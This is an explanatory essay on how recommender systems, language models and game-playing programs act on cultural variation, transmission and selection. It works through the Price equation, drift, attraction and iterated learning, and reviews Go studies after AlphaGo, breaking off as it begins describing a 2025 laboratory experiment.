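# AI Systems as a Selective Force in Human Cultural Evolution

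## Culture as an evolving system, and where machines enter it

Cultural evolution is the study of how ideas, skills, norms, words and tools change as people learn them from one another. Researchers think of culture as a second system of inheritance. Mesoudi (2024) points out in *Cultural Evolution* that human genes pass only from parents to children, while people pick up cultural information from parents, teachers, peers, books and the internet.

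Some of the sources people learn culture from are now machines. Recommender systems rank the songs, posts and people that each user comes across, and language models write recipes, essays and advice on request. These systems can affect which parts of culture spread and which disappear, much as schools and publishers can. Researchers still disagree about the size and direction of the effect.

### Variants, transmission and selection

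The field's usual definition of culture comes from Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007). They define culture as "information capable of affecting individuals' behavior" that people acquire from other members of their species through teaching, imitation and other kinds of social learning. Social learning is any learning influenced by other individuals or the things they have made, such as watching a neighbour cook or following a cookbook. Trying out ingredients alone is individual learning, though the distinction is blurry because other people bred the tomatoes and built the stove.

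Some cooks in a town add sugar to their tomato sauce to cut the acidity, others add grated carrot, and a few add neither. Each way of making the sauce is a *cultural variant*, one of several alternatives that people can learn from others, and the range of variants in the town is its *variation*. When a daughter learns the sauce from her father, or a newcomer learns it from a neighbor, that is *transmission*. If more people copy the carrot version than the sugar version, because it tastes better or because a well-known cook makes it, carrot becomes more common, and this change is *selection*. Carrot may also spread by luck, because the people who use it happened to have more guests that year (*drift*), or the recipe may change in the retelling (*transformation*).

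Learning a recipe is different from continuing to use it. Home cooks learn many recipes over the years but make most of them only once or twice, because they turn out fussy or bland. They keep using a few for decades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example to explain a model by Strimling, Enquist and Eriksson, in which a variant's success depends on both how many people learn it and how well it persists once learned.

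The sauce is a simple case in that a cook can swap carrot for sugar without changing much else. But many variants come in packages. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (Jansson, 2026) gives the example of ripped jeans, which have signalled poverty, punk rebellion and expensive casualness at different times, depending on the other clothes and attitudes around them. Counting how many people wear ripped jeans would miss most of these changes.

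### Where the theory came from

Charles Darwin wrote in 1871 that words and grammatical forms compete and that the favoured ones survive. The modern theory dates from two books of mathematical models, Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman's *Cultural Transmission and Evolution* (1981) and Boyd and Richerson's *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985). Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman distinguished between learning from parents, from other adults of the parents' generation and from peers, and found that culture changes faster when people learn from peers. Boyd and Richerson worked out what happens to a population when its members are choosy about whom and what they copy. Mesoudi calls this style of reasoning "population thinking". It needs mathematics because intuition is bad at predicting what many small individual choices add up to.

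A small model shows why. Let a fraction *f* of the town's cooks use sugar and the rest use carrot, and let each new cook copy one established cook at random. The expected share of sugar users among the new cooks is then also *f*. Copying alone does not make a common variant more common, a point set out in *Social learning may lead to population level conformity*. Boyd and Richerson changed one thing. In their model each learner looks at three people at random and adopts whatever the majority of the three do. The chance that a new cook uses sugar is now the chance that all three use it plus the chance that exactly two do:

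*f*³ + 3*f*²(1 − *f*)

With *f* at 0.6, this comes to 0.648. If each round of new cooks replaces the last, the share of sugar users rises from 60 percent to about 65, then 72, 80, 90 and 97. In a town that starts at 40 percent, the share falls to about 3 percent over the same five rounds. Two towns that start only slightly apart end up with different customs, even though nobody in either town judged one sauce better than the other.

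Joseph Fracchia and Richard Lewontin argued in 1999 that culture has nothing corresponding to biological reproduction or natural selection, and that forcing it into an evolutionary scheme leaves out power relations and the particular histories of groups. Nicolas Claidière and colleagues replied in 2014 by distinguishing three claims of increasing strength. The weakest is only that researchers can track how common each cultural variant is over time. The second is that some variants spread because they suit local conditions better. The strongest is that ideas copy themselves much as genes do. Few researchers now defend the strongest claim, and calling AI a selective force requires only the second.

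Another worry is that if selection depends on people's choices, and those choices depend on history and context, then calling the process "selection" may explain little that a historian could not. This worry is weaker where software does part of the selecting, because an experimenter can change a ranking rule and watch which variants spread.

### What people copy, and from whom

People copy selectively. Laland (2004) argued from theoretical models that indiscriminate copying would not benefit learners, and discussed rules they might follow instead, such as copying when uncertain, copying the majority and copying anyone who is doing better. Researchers call such rules *social learning strategies* or transmission biases. "Bias" here only means a departure from random copying, and a learner may follow a strategy without being aware of it.

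*Content-based* strategies depend on the variant itself. *Social Learning Strategies* (Kendal, Boogert and colleagues) reviews experiments in which people passed on information about relationships more readily than about the weather or the physical environment, and favoured stories that evoke disgust or relate to survival. A cook who adopts carrot after tasting both sauces also uses a content-based strategy.

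*Context-based* strategies depend on the situation, and the learner need not assess the variant at all. Three of them matter most for what follows:

- **Copying the majority**, or conformity, has a stricter meaning than in everyday speech. Bellamy, McKay and colleagues (2022), in *What is the extent of a frequency-dependent social learning strategy space?*, put it this way: if 75 percent of people braid their hair, a conformist braids hers with a probability above 0.75. Someone who does so with a probability of exactly 0.75 is merely copying at random.
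- **Copying the successful** means learning from people who visibly do well.
- **Copying the prestigious** means learning from people whom others respect, watch and copy. Prestige is an indirect cue to success, as *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige* explains, and it is useful when skill is hard to observe. It can also spill over from one subject to another. Kendal and colleagues report that Fijian villagers trust a successful yam grower's advice on medicinal plants.

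Experiments suggest that people use these strategies with some care. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* gathers evidence that some participants do not conform at all, and that participants as a group conform too little to maximize their earnings. They follow prestige only when it indicates success and they cannot see success directly. They also prefer a cultural model (anyone from whom others learn) whose prestige comes from the task at hand, which does not quite fit the example of the Fijian yam grower.

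People also combine strategies. One study found nine in a single population of adults, which makes it risky to infer a strategy from a population-level pattern. For example, a fashion may look like conformity when people are in fact copying their friends.

Kendal and colleagues also review the finding that children and chimpanzees prefer a behaviour that three individuals each show once to a behaviour that one individual shows three times. Adults are sensitive to whether the people they observe learned independently or from each other. But if five neighbours all got their sauce recipe from the same chatbot, a newcomer would see five cooks in agreement and could not easily tell that they shared one source.

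### Language models, preference tuning and recommender systems

A *language model* is a statistical model of text. Developers train it on a large body of human writing to estimate which words are likely to come next, and it produces new text by applying those estimates repeatedly. A chatbot is a language model with a conversational interface.

Developers then usually adjust the model by *preference tuning*, in which people rate its answers and further training makes the kinds of answer they rated highly more likely. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, put the number of paid raters in the tens of thousands. In their view, someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is dealing indirectly with these raters and with thousands of earlier job applicants.

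A *recommender system* ranks or suggests items, posts or people for each user. *Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes two common methods. Content filtering matches new items to what a user chose before, so a person who bought running shoes sees more running gear. Collaborative filtering compares users. If two people like the same films and music, the system may suggest to one a book the other enjoyed, without any information about its contents.

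Content filtering and popularity ranking both resemble social learning strategies. Content filtering selects items by their features, as a content-based strategy does. Popularity ranking counts other people's choices in advance, so a user who follows the majority doesn't have to.

### The machine culture framework

*Machine culture* was also the first paper to set out systematically how such software might fit into cultural evolution. Its fifteen authors include several leading researchers in the field, and it defines machine culture as culture that machines mediate or generate. Its definition of culture follows Richerson and Boyd's but refers to learning from "other individuals" without specifying that they belong to the same species. Taken literally, the older wording would have excluded anything a person learned from a chatbot, unless the chatbot counted as a channel for the people who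 wrote its training text.

Brinkmann and colleagues describe three developments that greatly changed European culture between 1300 and 1600: new variants from China such as gunpowder, a new means of transmission in the printing press, and a new direction of selection when Renaissance readers turned back to classical ideals. Their central claim is that intelligent machines act on variation, transmission and selection all at once, and they distinguish four ways in which machines enter the process.

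1. Machines generate variants. An image generator asked for an armchair in the shape of an avocado combines two things that nobody had much reason to combine, and the Go program AlphaGo found moves that human players had not.
2. Machines transmit variants, and may alter them on the way. A chatbot that explains how to make tomato sauce is doing what a neighbour or a cookbook used to do.
3. Machines select among variants. A video site that puts the carrot sauce at the top of the page gives it more chances of being copied.
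4. People select among machines. Raters do so during preference tuning, developers do so when they choose training data, and customers do so when they pick one chatbot over another.

The fourth completes a loop in which people's preferences shape the machines, and the machines then influence what people learn and come to like. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) restates the framework, including this loop, and describes AI as both a generator and a gatekeeper of culture.

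The framework is a way of sorting effects, and Brinkmann and colleagues were open about how little evidence they had in 2023. They headed their table of possible effects "Tentative conjectures". Several entries allow for opposite outcomes, so they can guide research, but no result could count against them. For example, image generators might help people take part in creative work or crowd them out, and language models might amplify existing biases or reduce them.

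Machines' effect on culture is hard to measure because tools have always shaped culture, so there is no untouched baseline for comparison. Social scientists also now use language models to measure culture while the public uses the same models to produce it. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) argues, by analogy with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, that as these models get better at measuring a culture's current state, they get worse at forecasting its future. The analogy is loose, but the problem is real, because a forecast made with a tool that is itself changing the culture may not hold for long.

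Brinkmann and colleagues describe two opposite dangers. In the first, market power and regulation leave only a few "monolithic" models, and cultural diversity shrinks as everyone draws on the same sources. Training models on text written by earlier models could make this worse. They call the second danger the "Tower of Babel", after the biblical story in which God confuses the builders' language and scatters them. In this scenario, each person has a personalized model that confirms their existing beliefs, and people lose the shared picture of the world they need to talk to each other.

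These two dangers could happen together, so they are not two ends of one scale. People might come to write in much the same style while their political beliefs moved further apart. Which danger looks more pressing therefore depends partly on what a researcher measures, and according to the paper, nobody yet knows what a healthy level of diversity would be.

### How AI differs from print and broadcasting

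Farrell and colleagues class large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, as technologies that let people use what other people know. They object to treating the models as intelligent agents. In a separate note, Cosma Shalizi, one of the four authors, defines a cultural technology as one that modifies how culture passes between minds, as printing and sound recording did (Shalizi, 2025). Culture always passes through something outside those minds, such as speech or a diagram.

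Language models modify culture as they transmit it, which print and broadcasting did not do. A printing press produces the same words in every copy of an edition, and a television station sends one programme to all its viewers at once. Editors and producers select what goes out, but the machinery only copies it. A language model can turn a plain argument into flowery metaphor or reduce ornate prose to a few sentences. When a user asks for a tomato sauce recipe, it writes one that may match no single recipe in its training data. It also answers each person separately, so a user who mentions an allergy and another who has no onions get different recipes.

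Neither feature is new on its own. Storytellers have always recomposed, and a good teacher adapts to each pupil. Brinkmann and colleagues liken these machines to books, because they store culture durably, and to teachers, because they converse. But no book or teacher could hold a separate conversation with each of millions of people, as a single AI system can. This makes two fears plausible: that culture will become uniform because the conversations share a source, and that it will fragment into a Babel because each person has a different one.

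Farrell and colleagues leave the outcome open but give a reason to expect some pull towards uniformity. Large models reproduce patterns well on average, so they tend to be most accurate about what is common in their training data and least accurate about what is rare. A cook who asks for the sauce of one particular valley, which few people have written down, may well get something closer to the sauce that everyone makes. Farrell and colleagues think designers could counter this, for instance by building several models with different perspectives and having them debate each other.

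## Selection, transformation and drift

Suppose a cook asks a chatbot for a sauce recipe from a particular valley and gets something close to the usual sauce. Strictly speaking, this is transformation rather than selection, because the recipe itself changed and neither recipe was copied more often than the other. A video site that lists the usual sauce first and the valley's sauce on page nine can reduce variety just as much, but it does so by selection, since both recipes stay the same and the usual one reaches more cooks.

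People loosely use "selective force" for both selection and transformation. Strictly speaking, software is a selective force when it leads people to copy some variants more often than others, and it causes transformation when it alters variants as it passes them on. Anyone trying to save the valley's sauce needs to know which is happening, because a new ranking rule would not stop a chatbot from rewriting the recipe.

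### The Price equation

George Price, a chemist who took up evolutionary theory in London, found an equation around 1970 that separates the two effects. He developed it for genes but expected the same mathematics to work for other things that change over time:

w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

To apply it to writing, take all the texts people write in one month and all those they write the next month, after reading the first batch. Assume for simplicity that each later text takes after one earlier text. Let *z* be a feature of an earlier text, here 1 if the text contains a certain word and 0 if it doesn't. The average, z̄, is then the share of earlier texts with the word. *Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics* also points out this special case. Δz̄ is the change in that share from one month to the next. A text's fitness, *w*, is the number of later texts that take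 after it, and w̄ is the average fitness.

The first term on the right, selection, is the covariance of fitness and the feature. It is positive if texts with the word have more descendants than texts without it, negative if they have fewer, and zero if the word makes no difference. In the second term, transformation, Δz is the difference between a text and its descendants. Multiplying by *w* gives much-copied texts more weight, and E is the average over all the earlier texts.

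*Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) sets out the derivation, which takes only a few lines. The share of later texts with the word is E(w(z + Δz)) divided by w̄. Subtracting the old share, z̄, and multiplying by w̄ gives E(wz) − w̄z̄ + E(wΔz). The first two terms are, by definition, the covariance of w and z.

Since the equation follows from definitions alone, it is always true and predicts nothing. One group of critics compared it to a footballer saying that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replied that a child learning the game needs to know that. He thinks the equation is useful because it defines selection in a way that fits any population, living or not.

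### A word that spreads in two ways

Suppose a word appears in 10 percent of texts. A feed begins to show those texts 1.5 times as often as the rest, and readers copy in proportion to what they see. Average fitness is then 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 1, or 1.05. The covariance, E(wz) − w̄z̄, is 0.15 − 0.105, or 0.045. The second term is zero because the feed alters no text. Dividing 0.045 by 1.05 gives the increase in the word's frequency, which is 4.3 percentage points, to 14.3 percent.

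Without the feed, people could instead run their drafts through a chatbot that adds the word to 5 percent of the texts that lack it. Every text has the same number of descendants, so the covariance is zero. The second term is 5 percent of 90 percent, which is again 0.045, and the share rises to 14.5 percent.

After one round, nobody could tell the two apart by counting words. If the feed and the chatbot keep working at the same rate, the paths separate:

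| Round | Feed, starting at 10% | Chatbot, starting at 10% | Feed, starting at 0% | Chatbot, starting at 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.3% | 14.5% | 0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 20.0% | 18.8% | 0% | 9.8% |
| 5 | 45.8% | 30.4% | 0% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 86.5% | 46.1% | 0% | 40.1% |

The feed can change the word's share only when some texts have the word and others don't. Price showed that the covariance equals the variance of the feature multiplied by the slope of fitness against it, and the variance is greatest when half the texts have the word. The feed's largest gain, about 10 points, therefore comes in the sixth round, as the share passes one half. If no texts have the word, the feed has no effect, so a feed cannot explain the first appearance of a word that nobody used before a chatbot came out. The chatbot's gain depends only on how many texts still lack the word, so it is largest at the start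 and then shrinks.

Real cases are seldom this clear, because different processes can produce the same trend. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (Nettle, 2020) describes a simulation of 1,000 singers over 20 generations, in which each singer learned from five members of the previous generation. The simulation measured how unpredictable the songs were. In the first run, singers with simpler songs attracted more learners. In the second, learners chose teachers at random but forgot details and filled the gaps with something more obvious. In the third, singers with complicated songs attracted more learners, who then simplified what they had heard. Songs became simpler along almost identical curves in all three runs, although selection caused the trend in the first, played no part in the second and worked against it in the third.

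The same can happen with the word. If the feed still shows texts with the word 1.5 times as often, but a chatbot removes the word from 40 percent of the copies, selection contributes 0.045 and transformation −0.06. The share of texts with the word falls from 10 percent to 8.6. An observer who saw only the totals might conclude that the feed was showing those texts less often than others.

To find the cause of a cultural trend, researchers have to know who copied whom. Nettle warns that finding this out is much harder than counting offspring, and that a steady trend alone is not enough to identify its cause. A platform at least records what it showed to whom, but not what readers took from it.

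### Drift and the number of sources

Chance also changes how common a variant is. If 10 percent of people use a variant, and the next round of learners copies 1,000 separate people picked at random, the share among those 1,000 will vary around 10 percent with a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000), or about 1 percentage point. If all the learners copy the same five sources, the standard deviation is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 5), or about 13 points, regardless of how many learners there are.

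With five sources, the share cannot stay at 10 percent. There is a 59 percent chance that none of the five uses the variant and it disappears in a single round, a 33 percent chance that exactly one does and the share doubles to 20 percent, and an 8 percent chance that the share jumps to 40 percent or more. The average across these outcomes is still 10 percent, because drift does not systematically raise or lower the share, but copying alone cannot bring back a variant that has disappeared.

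The five sources are only partly comparable to five chatbots. The calculation assumes that each source has one variant and always passes it on. A language model that used the word in 10 percent of its texts, as its training data did, would keep the variant in use by itself. Drift on this scale becomes a danger when each model gives everybody one answer. It would be worse if the models had learned from the same data and all gave the same answer, since five sources that always agree count as one, and the standard deviation for one source is 30 points.

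Drift can also look like selection in hindsight. Suppose one chatbot happens to use an unusual word and becomes popular for unrelated reasons. Texts with the word will have more descendants, so the covariance is positive. Gardner replaces a text's actual number of descendants with its expected number, averaged over everything that might have happened. This removes the effect of luck, so any remaining covariance is selection. Nobody can observe that average directly, so estimating it requires repeated trials or a model of how people choose.

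### Selection or attraction?

Researchers who follow Boyd and Richerson usually treat culture as a competition between variants that people copy fairly faithfully. Baby names fit this model, since parents mostly choose existing names and keep the spelling. The anthropologist Dan Sperber has argued since the 1990s that people instead reconstruct most culture as they pass it on. People who retell Cinderella, for example, rebuild the story from what they remember and what makes sense to them. The pumpkin coach and the wicked stepmother keep reappearing because they are easy to remember. Sperber calls such features *attractors*, forms towards which repeated retelling tends to push a story.

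On this view, traditions can be stable even when copying is poor. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, give the example of a student who takes notes from a lecturer's misspelled slide and corrects the error without thinking. They also offer a small model of how English speakers pronounce "data". Each use of the older, Latin-sounding pronunciation leads to five more of the same and four of "day-ta". Each "day-ta" leads to five more of the same but only 0.1 of the older one, because "day-ta" fits better with the rest of English. Even if "day-ta" starts at one use in a thousand, it settles at 86 percent after about 40 steps. Both pronunciations reproduce themselves equally well, but "day-ta" becomes more common because learners convert the older form into it far more often than the reverse.

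Claidière and colleagues conclude that selection is the special case of attraction in which each variant produces almost only copies of itself. Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015), in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, object that "attraction" in this extended sense covers any directional change, and so becomes another name for cultural evolution. They prefer a narrow sense that covers only transformation. They also argue that Boyd and Richerson had already modelled transformation in 1985 as *guided variation*, in which people change what they have learned in a consistent direction and then pass it on.

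The dispute over terms reflects a disagreement about whether selection or transformation wins when the two conflict. Joseph Henrich and Boyd built a model in 2002 in which beliefs about the moon range from a being with intentions to a rock. In-between beliefs are unstable, so each learner slides toward one of the two extremes, which are called attractors. If people are even slightly more inclined to copy those who believe the moon is a rock, everyone ends up believing it, however strong the pull of the other extreme. Claidière and Sperber answered in 2007 that this result depends on assuming that the most-copied belief is an attractor and that nobody ever escapes an attractor's pull. If people most admire an in-between belief, the population slides to whichever extreme is pulling at that point. If beliefs can sometimes escape, the outcome depends on the strength of both forces.

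Acerbi and Mesoudi find the reply more convincing. It implies that a feed designed to promote balanced posts may not produce balanced opinions if each retelling, by a person or a chatbot, tips the argument to one side.

Experiments can separate the forces, though few researchers have tried. Kimmo Eriksson and Julie Coultas had some participants retell stories along a chain and had others choose which stories to read and pass on unaltered. Disgusting material did better in both groups. Acerbi and Mesoudi point out that the mildest material vanished when people could only choose, but some of it survived when people could only retell. Selection seems to have been the stronger force here, though one experiment on disgust is weak evidence about culture in general.

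Morin (2016), in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, accepts much of the proposed reconciliation but rejects treating attraction as a form of guided variation. He imagines a faulty photocopier that makes every copy slightly darker than the original. If each copy is fed back in, the page eventually turns black, and the machine then copies it perfectly. Someone who saw only these later copies would think the machine worked. Morin argues that human transmission may look faithful for the same reason, because the traditions that survive are those that people's minds no longer distort.

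Morin thinks people often learn something from others and change it in a single step, whereas guided variation treats these as separate steps. Many of the errors in medieval manuscripts began as attempts to correct errors. Monks used their knowledge of Latin to restore damaged words, which sometimes recovered the original and sometimes produced a new reading. Chatbots fit this description well. When asked to tidy a paragraph, a chatbot may correct a misspelled common word and replace a correctly spelled rare word with a more familiar one. It makes both changes by producing likely text.

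When Acerbi and Mesoudi were writing, digital media seemed to be pushing culture towards exact copying, since sharing a post reproduces it perfectly. They cited a study of Facebook posts that users had to copy and paste by hand, which found changes in about 11 percent of the copies. Conservatives, for instance, changed a line about people who can't afford health insurance into one about government involvement in health care. Language models reverse the trend by making it as easy to reword a text as to forward it.

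### Chains of learners

Attraction theory does not specify where a chain of retellings will end up. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, proved where it ends up for one idealised kind of learner. In *iterated learning*, the first person hears some sentences, guesses which language produced them and speaks to the next person, who does the same. Each learner has exactly one successor, so, as Nettle notes, these chains contain no selection. Any change must come from transformation or chance.

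Griffiths and Kalish modeled a chain of learners, each learning a language from the one before, and assumed that they follow Bayes' rule. Each learner starts with a *prior*, the probability of each possible language before hearing any evidence, and combines it with the evidence to get a *posterior*, the updated probabilities. Some learners then *sample* from the posterior, so they adopt a language with a 30 percent posterior probability 30 percent of the time. For these learners, the chance that someone far down the chain speaks a given language equals that language's prior probability. Neither the language at the start of the chain nor the amount of evidence each learner hears changes this result, though more evidence can slow the process.

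For example, suppose there are two languages, A and B. Every learner's prior gives A a 70 percent chance, and each learner hears one sentence, which points to the speaker's true language 90 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, a learner whose teacher speaks B ends up speaking A about 28 percent of the time, and a learner whose teacher speaks A ends up speaking B about 12 percent of the time. If the first teacher speaks B, the chance of speaking A is 28 percent for the first learner, 45 percent for the second, 65 percent for the fifth and 70 percent for the tenth. It then stays at 70 percent, because at that point a switch from A to B is as likely as a switch from B to A.

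Other learners *maximise*, always adopting the most probable language. In the same example, they adopt whichever language the sentence they hear points to, errors in the two directions cancel out, and the chain settles at 50 percent A. With a prior of 95 percent for A, a single sentence never outweighs the prior, so every learner adopts A. Maximising can therefore erase a mild bias or make a strong one decide every learner's choice, depending on how much evidence passes between learners.

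The proof assumes that everyone has the same prior and learns from one predecessor. Its conclusion can fail when learners hear several people at once, or when the things they talk about constrain what they say. Within those limits, it suggests that a text passed repeatedly through the same chatbot should lose the marks of its first author and come to resemble what the model tends to write, because a language model's learned probabilities act somewhat like a prior. This prediction needs to be tested in experiments, since language models are not exact Bayesian learners and developers can set them to behave more like samplers or more like maximisers.

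Something similar happens in human transmission chains, since people share many biases. But people also differ, so one person's quirks can undo another's. When millions of people use one chatbot, their texts all pass through the same biases, including the arbitrary ones.

### Some hard cases

Brinkmann and colleagues state that recommender systems add no variants of their own but affect which ones people keep and pass on. This is true of the software, but writers who learn what the feed ranks highly start to change their texts. Ranking is still selection, though part of its effect on culture then comes through these changes, which are a form of transformation. A count of who saw what would miss that part.

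A chatbot's paraphrase is transformation if the unit is the text. If the unit is the word, it looks more like selection, because the model replaces one existing word with another, such as "delve", which chatbots made famous. Acerbi and Mesoudi show the same ambiguity in Cinderella. A retelling keeps the plot but changes the sentences, and a short summary may use only words from the longer version. Morin concedes that his own study of portraits, in which sitters came to look straight at the viewer over time, is also ambiguous. Painters selected portraits with a direct gaze if the unit is the portrait, but each transformed the style of his elders if the unit is the painter. Researchers can choose which unit to use, but they have to choose before measuring and then keep to it.

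Autocomplete can involve either transformation or selection. If a writer is about to type "huge" and accepts her phone's suggestion of "large" instead, the software has changed what she passes on, which is transformation. If she had no word in mind and picks "large" from three suggestions, the process is selection, as in a feed, because placement on the screen determines which existing word gets used. An experimenter could distinguish the two by asking some writers to note down the word they have in mind, if any, before the suggestions appear.

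In preference tuning, a rater performs selection by choosing between two answers. The tuned model then applies that preference when it rewrites other people's drafts, so the rater's selection leads to the transformation of those texts.

### Does selection need an agent?

Farrell and colleagues might object to much of this vocabulary, because they see large models as technologies like markets and not as agents. A market price condenses detailed information about supply and demand into one number that people can act on, and a large model does something similar with text. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi call it a category error to see such models as "self-motivated agents in the making". It may seem odd to say that a language model selects if it has no motives.

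Selection in Price's sense, as Gardner describes it, involves units such as texts, a population of them, a feature that varies and a measure of fitness. It doesn't require an agent with preferences. A drought that kills shallow-rooted plants selects for deep roots without preferring them. The comparison with markets supports this point, because prices drive some products out and spread others without any single person deciding which. A feed can therefore still be called a selective force even if Farrell and colleagues are right about agency.

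Transformation doesn't need an agent either. In *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, Shalizi (2025) denies that language models have goals even in the way a thermostat does. A footnote playfully allows one exception, that a model's goal might be to forget the user's prompt and go on producing its own typical text forever. Each word the model writes takes it, on average, a little closer to that state. The same mathematics describes how a chain of learners converges on their prior, though none of them is aiming for it.

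Agency would matter for other questions. A system that pursued a cultural aim could change tactics when people resisted, which a drought cannot do, so past covariances would be a poor guide to its next move. The claim that language models are not agents has also become harder to defend since early 2025, because companies now use them to build systems that carry out tasks on their own. James Evans, one of the four authors, has since co-written the paper by Guilbeault and colleagues, which keeps the word "technology" but also calls the model "a new actor rewriting" the cultural field.

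The technology view causes a more practical difficulty for the Price equation, which needs countable links between ancestors and descendants. If a chatbot is a source, a million people who ask it for a cover letter share one ancestor. If it is a channel, as Farrell and colleagues suggest, each of them has thousands of ancestors, the earlier applicants whose letters were in the training data. Drift looks enormous under the first description and negligible under the second. The useful test for drift is whether different users get the same accidental features. If a million letters share a quirk that was rare in the earlier applicants' letters, the model is acting as one source, regardless of its training data.

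Nettle quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's warning that with too many parents there are no parents at all, and a model trained on much of the internet comes close to that. The equation also assumes that influence runs one way, but in conversation, a user who rejects a draft and asks for another influences the model's text as well as being influenced by it. Some links between training documents and outputs may still be recoverable. Shalizi mentions influence functions, a statistical method for estimating how much each training document contributed to a given output, but only people with access to the model and its data can use them.

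## New variants made by machines

A machine can produce a new cultural variant by combining human material, as a language model can do with the writing it learned from. It can also search by trial and error, which can start without any human examples.

### Recombination and search

The image generator's avocado armchair is a recombination of human material. Brinkmann and colleagues note in *Machine culture* that researchers still disagree about whether such systems can get beyond the human concepts in their training data. In one attempt, developers built an image generator that deliberately avoided every established artistic style, and people rated its pictures as more creative than prestigious contemporary works by human artists. Much human invention is recombination too, so a variant made of old parts can still be new. (Whether people who all use the same model end up writing alike is a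 separate matter.)

In *reinforcement learning*, a form of search, a program tries actions, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that scored well. The program needs a score but no examples. A computer can play a board game to the end millions of times and record who won, but a person has to taste a tomato sauce to judge it. Search therefore finds new variants mostly where a machine can easily check success, as in games, mathematics and some automated chemistry.

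Many systems learn both from human examples and from their own trial and error. AlphaGo, a program by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, first learned to imitate human games of Go from a large database and then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started without any human games. It rediscovered strategies that people had worked out over centuries and then found better ones.

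### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. In March 2016, AlphaGo won four games out of five against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. Players traditionally secure territory near the edges early in a game, but on move 37 of the second game AlphaGo placed a stone further towards the centre than this tradition allowed. The program calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play the move. Lee said afterwards that AlphaGo's moves had made him question human creativity.

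To find out whether human Go players learned from AI, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They measured the quality of each move with KataGo, a program that plays better than any human. KataGo picked its own best move in the same position and estimated the player's chance of winning after each of the two moves. If the chance is 55 percent after KataGo's move and 52 percent after the human's, the human move loses 3 points and scores 97.

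Each game's novelty score was 60 minus the number of the first move that produced a sequence never seen in any earlier game in the archive, so a game whose first new sequence came at move 10 scored 50.

The quality of moves hardly changed for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016. Novelty had been declining, because a growing archive makes it harder to be first, and then it jumped. Novel moves also improved more than other moves. Before 2016, they scored 0.61 points lower on average. After 2016, the average rose by 1.11 points for novel moves and 0.60 for other moves, which narrowed the gap to 0.09.

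### Copying the machine or finding new moves

Shin and colleagues tested in several ways whether professionals had simply memorized what the programs play. In one test, they excluded the human moves that matched KataGo's first choice, about 40 percent of the total. Among the remaining moves, both quality and novelty still rose after 2016.

The quality of play also rose later in the game, from move 21 to move 50. By move 21, 99 percent of games have reached a sequence that nobody had played before, so a memorized opening is of little use from there on. Quality also rose for replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's preferred line, where a player who had only memorized that line would not know how to respond.

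In a last test, the researchers had KataGo play itself to generate 600,000 moves and added them to the archive, dated just before the programs appeared. Human moves that repeated one of these no longer counted as new, but the jump in novelty barely changed.

These tests rule out pure copying of KataGo, but some of the "human" moves may have come from another program, since KataGo's second choice may be that program's first. Shin and colleagues also compare one period with another, without a control group of professionals who never saw the programs. They leave open whether novelty caused the better play or only accompanied it.

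Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, cite a replay of 300 years of recorded Go games in which human players' moves increasingly matched those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. The match rate rose most steeply from 2017, when such a program became available to the public. This timing hints that players may have needed a program they could consult at home more than the example of one famous match. An earlier study of Go, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), supports this interpretation with evidence that people's decisions improve when they can observe an AI's reasoning.

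### A better solution that people dropped

Game records don't show who learned what from whom, so researchers have also built small cultures in the laboratory. In a 2022 experiment by Brinkmann and colleagues, 177 people played a game on a network of six points. Each move between points changed the player's score, with results ranging from a loss of 100 to a gain of 140, and players had 15 seconds to choose a path of eight moves. People tend to stop considering a route that starts with a large loss, even when it leads to a larger gain. The team chose 400 networks where this habit lowers the score and 400 where it helps.

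The researchers ran two chains of eight players on each network, 1,600 chains in all. Each player saw the previous player's path and score before choosing their own path. In half the chains, an algorithm took the second position. The researchers had tuned it to do about as well overall as a person but, unlike people, to accept early losses readily. Players did not know whether they were watching a person or a machine.

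On the networks where the human habit does harm, the player directly after the algorithm scored about 31 points more than expected. The next player scored about 13 points more, which could have been chance, and later players had no advantage. Players copied about 17 percent fewer moves from the algorithm than from a human path with the same score. The content of the solution put them off, as they also copied less from human paths that contained large losses. Distrust of machines can't explain the difference, because players didn't know which paths came from the algorithm.

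This result is close to what Griffiths and Kalish's proof would predict. Each player learned from a single predecessor, and over the chain the players' behavior drifted back to what they were already inclined to do.

### A better solution that people kept

A second experiment, reported in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025), had a different result. The researchers recruited 1,155 people for 30 small populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 of the populations, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines, while the other 15 populations had only people.

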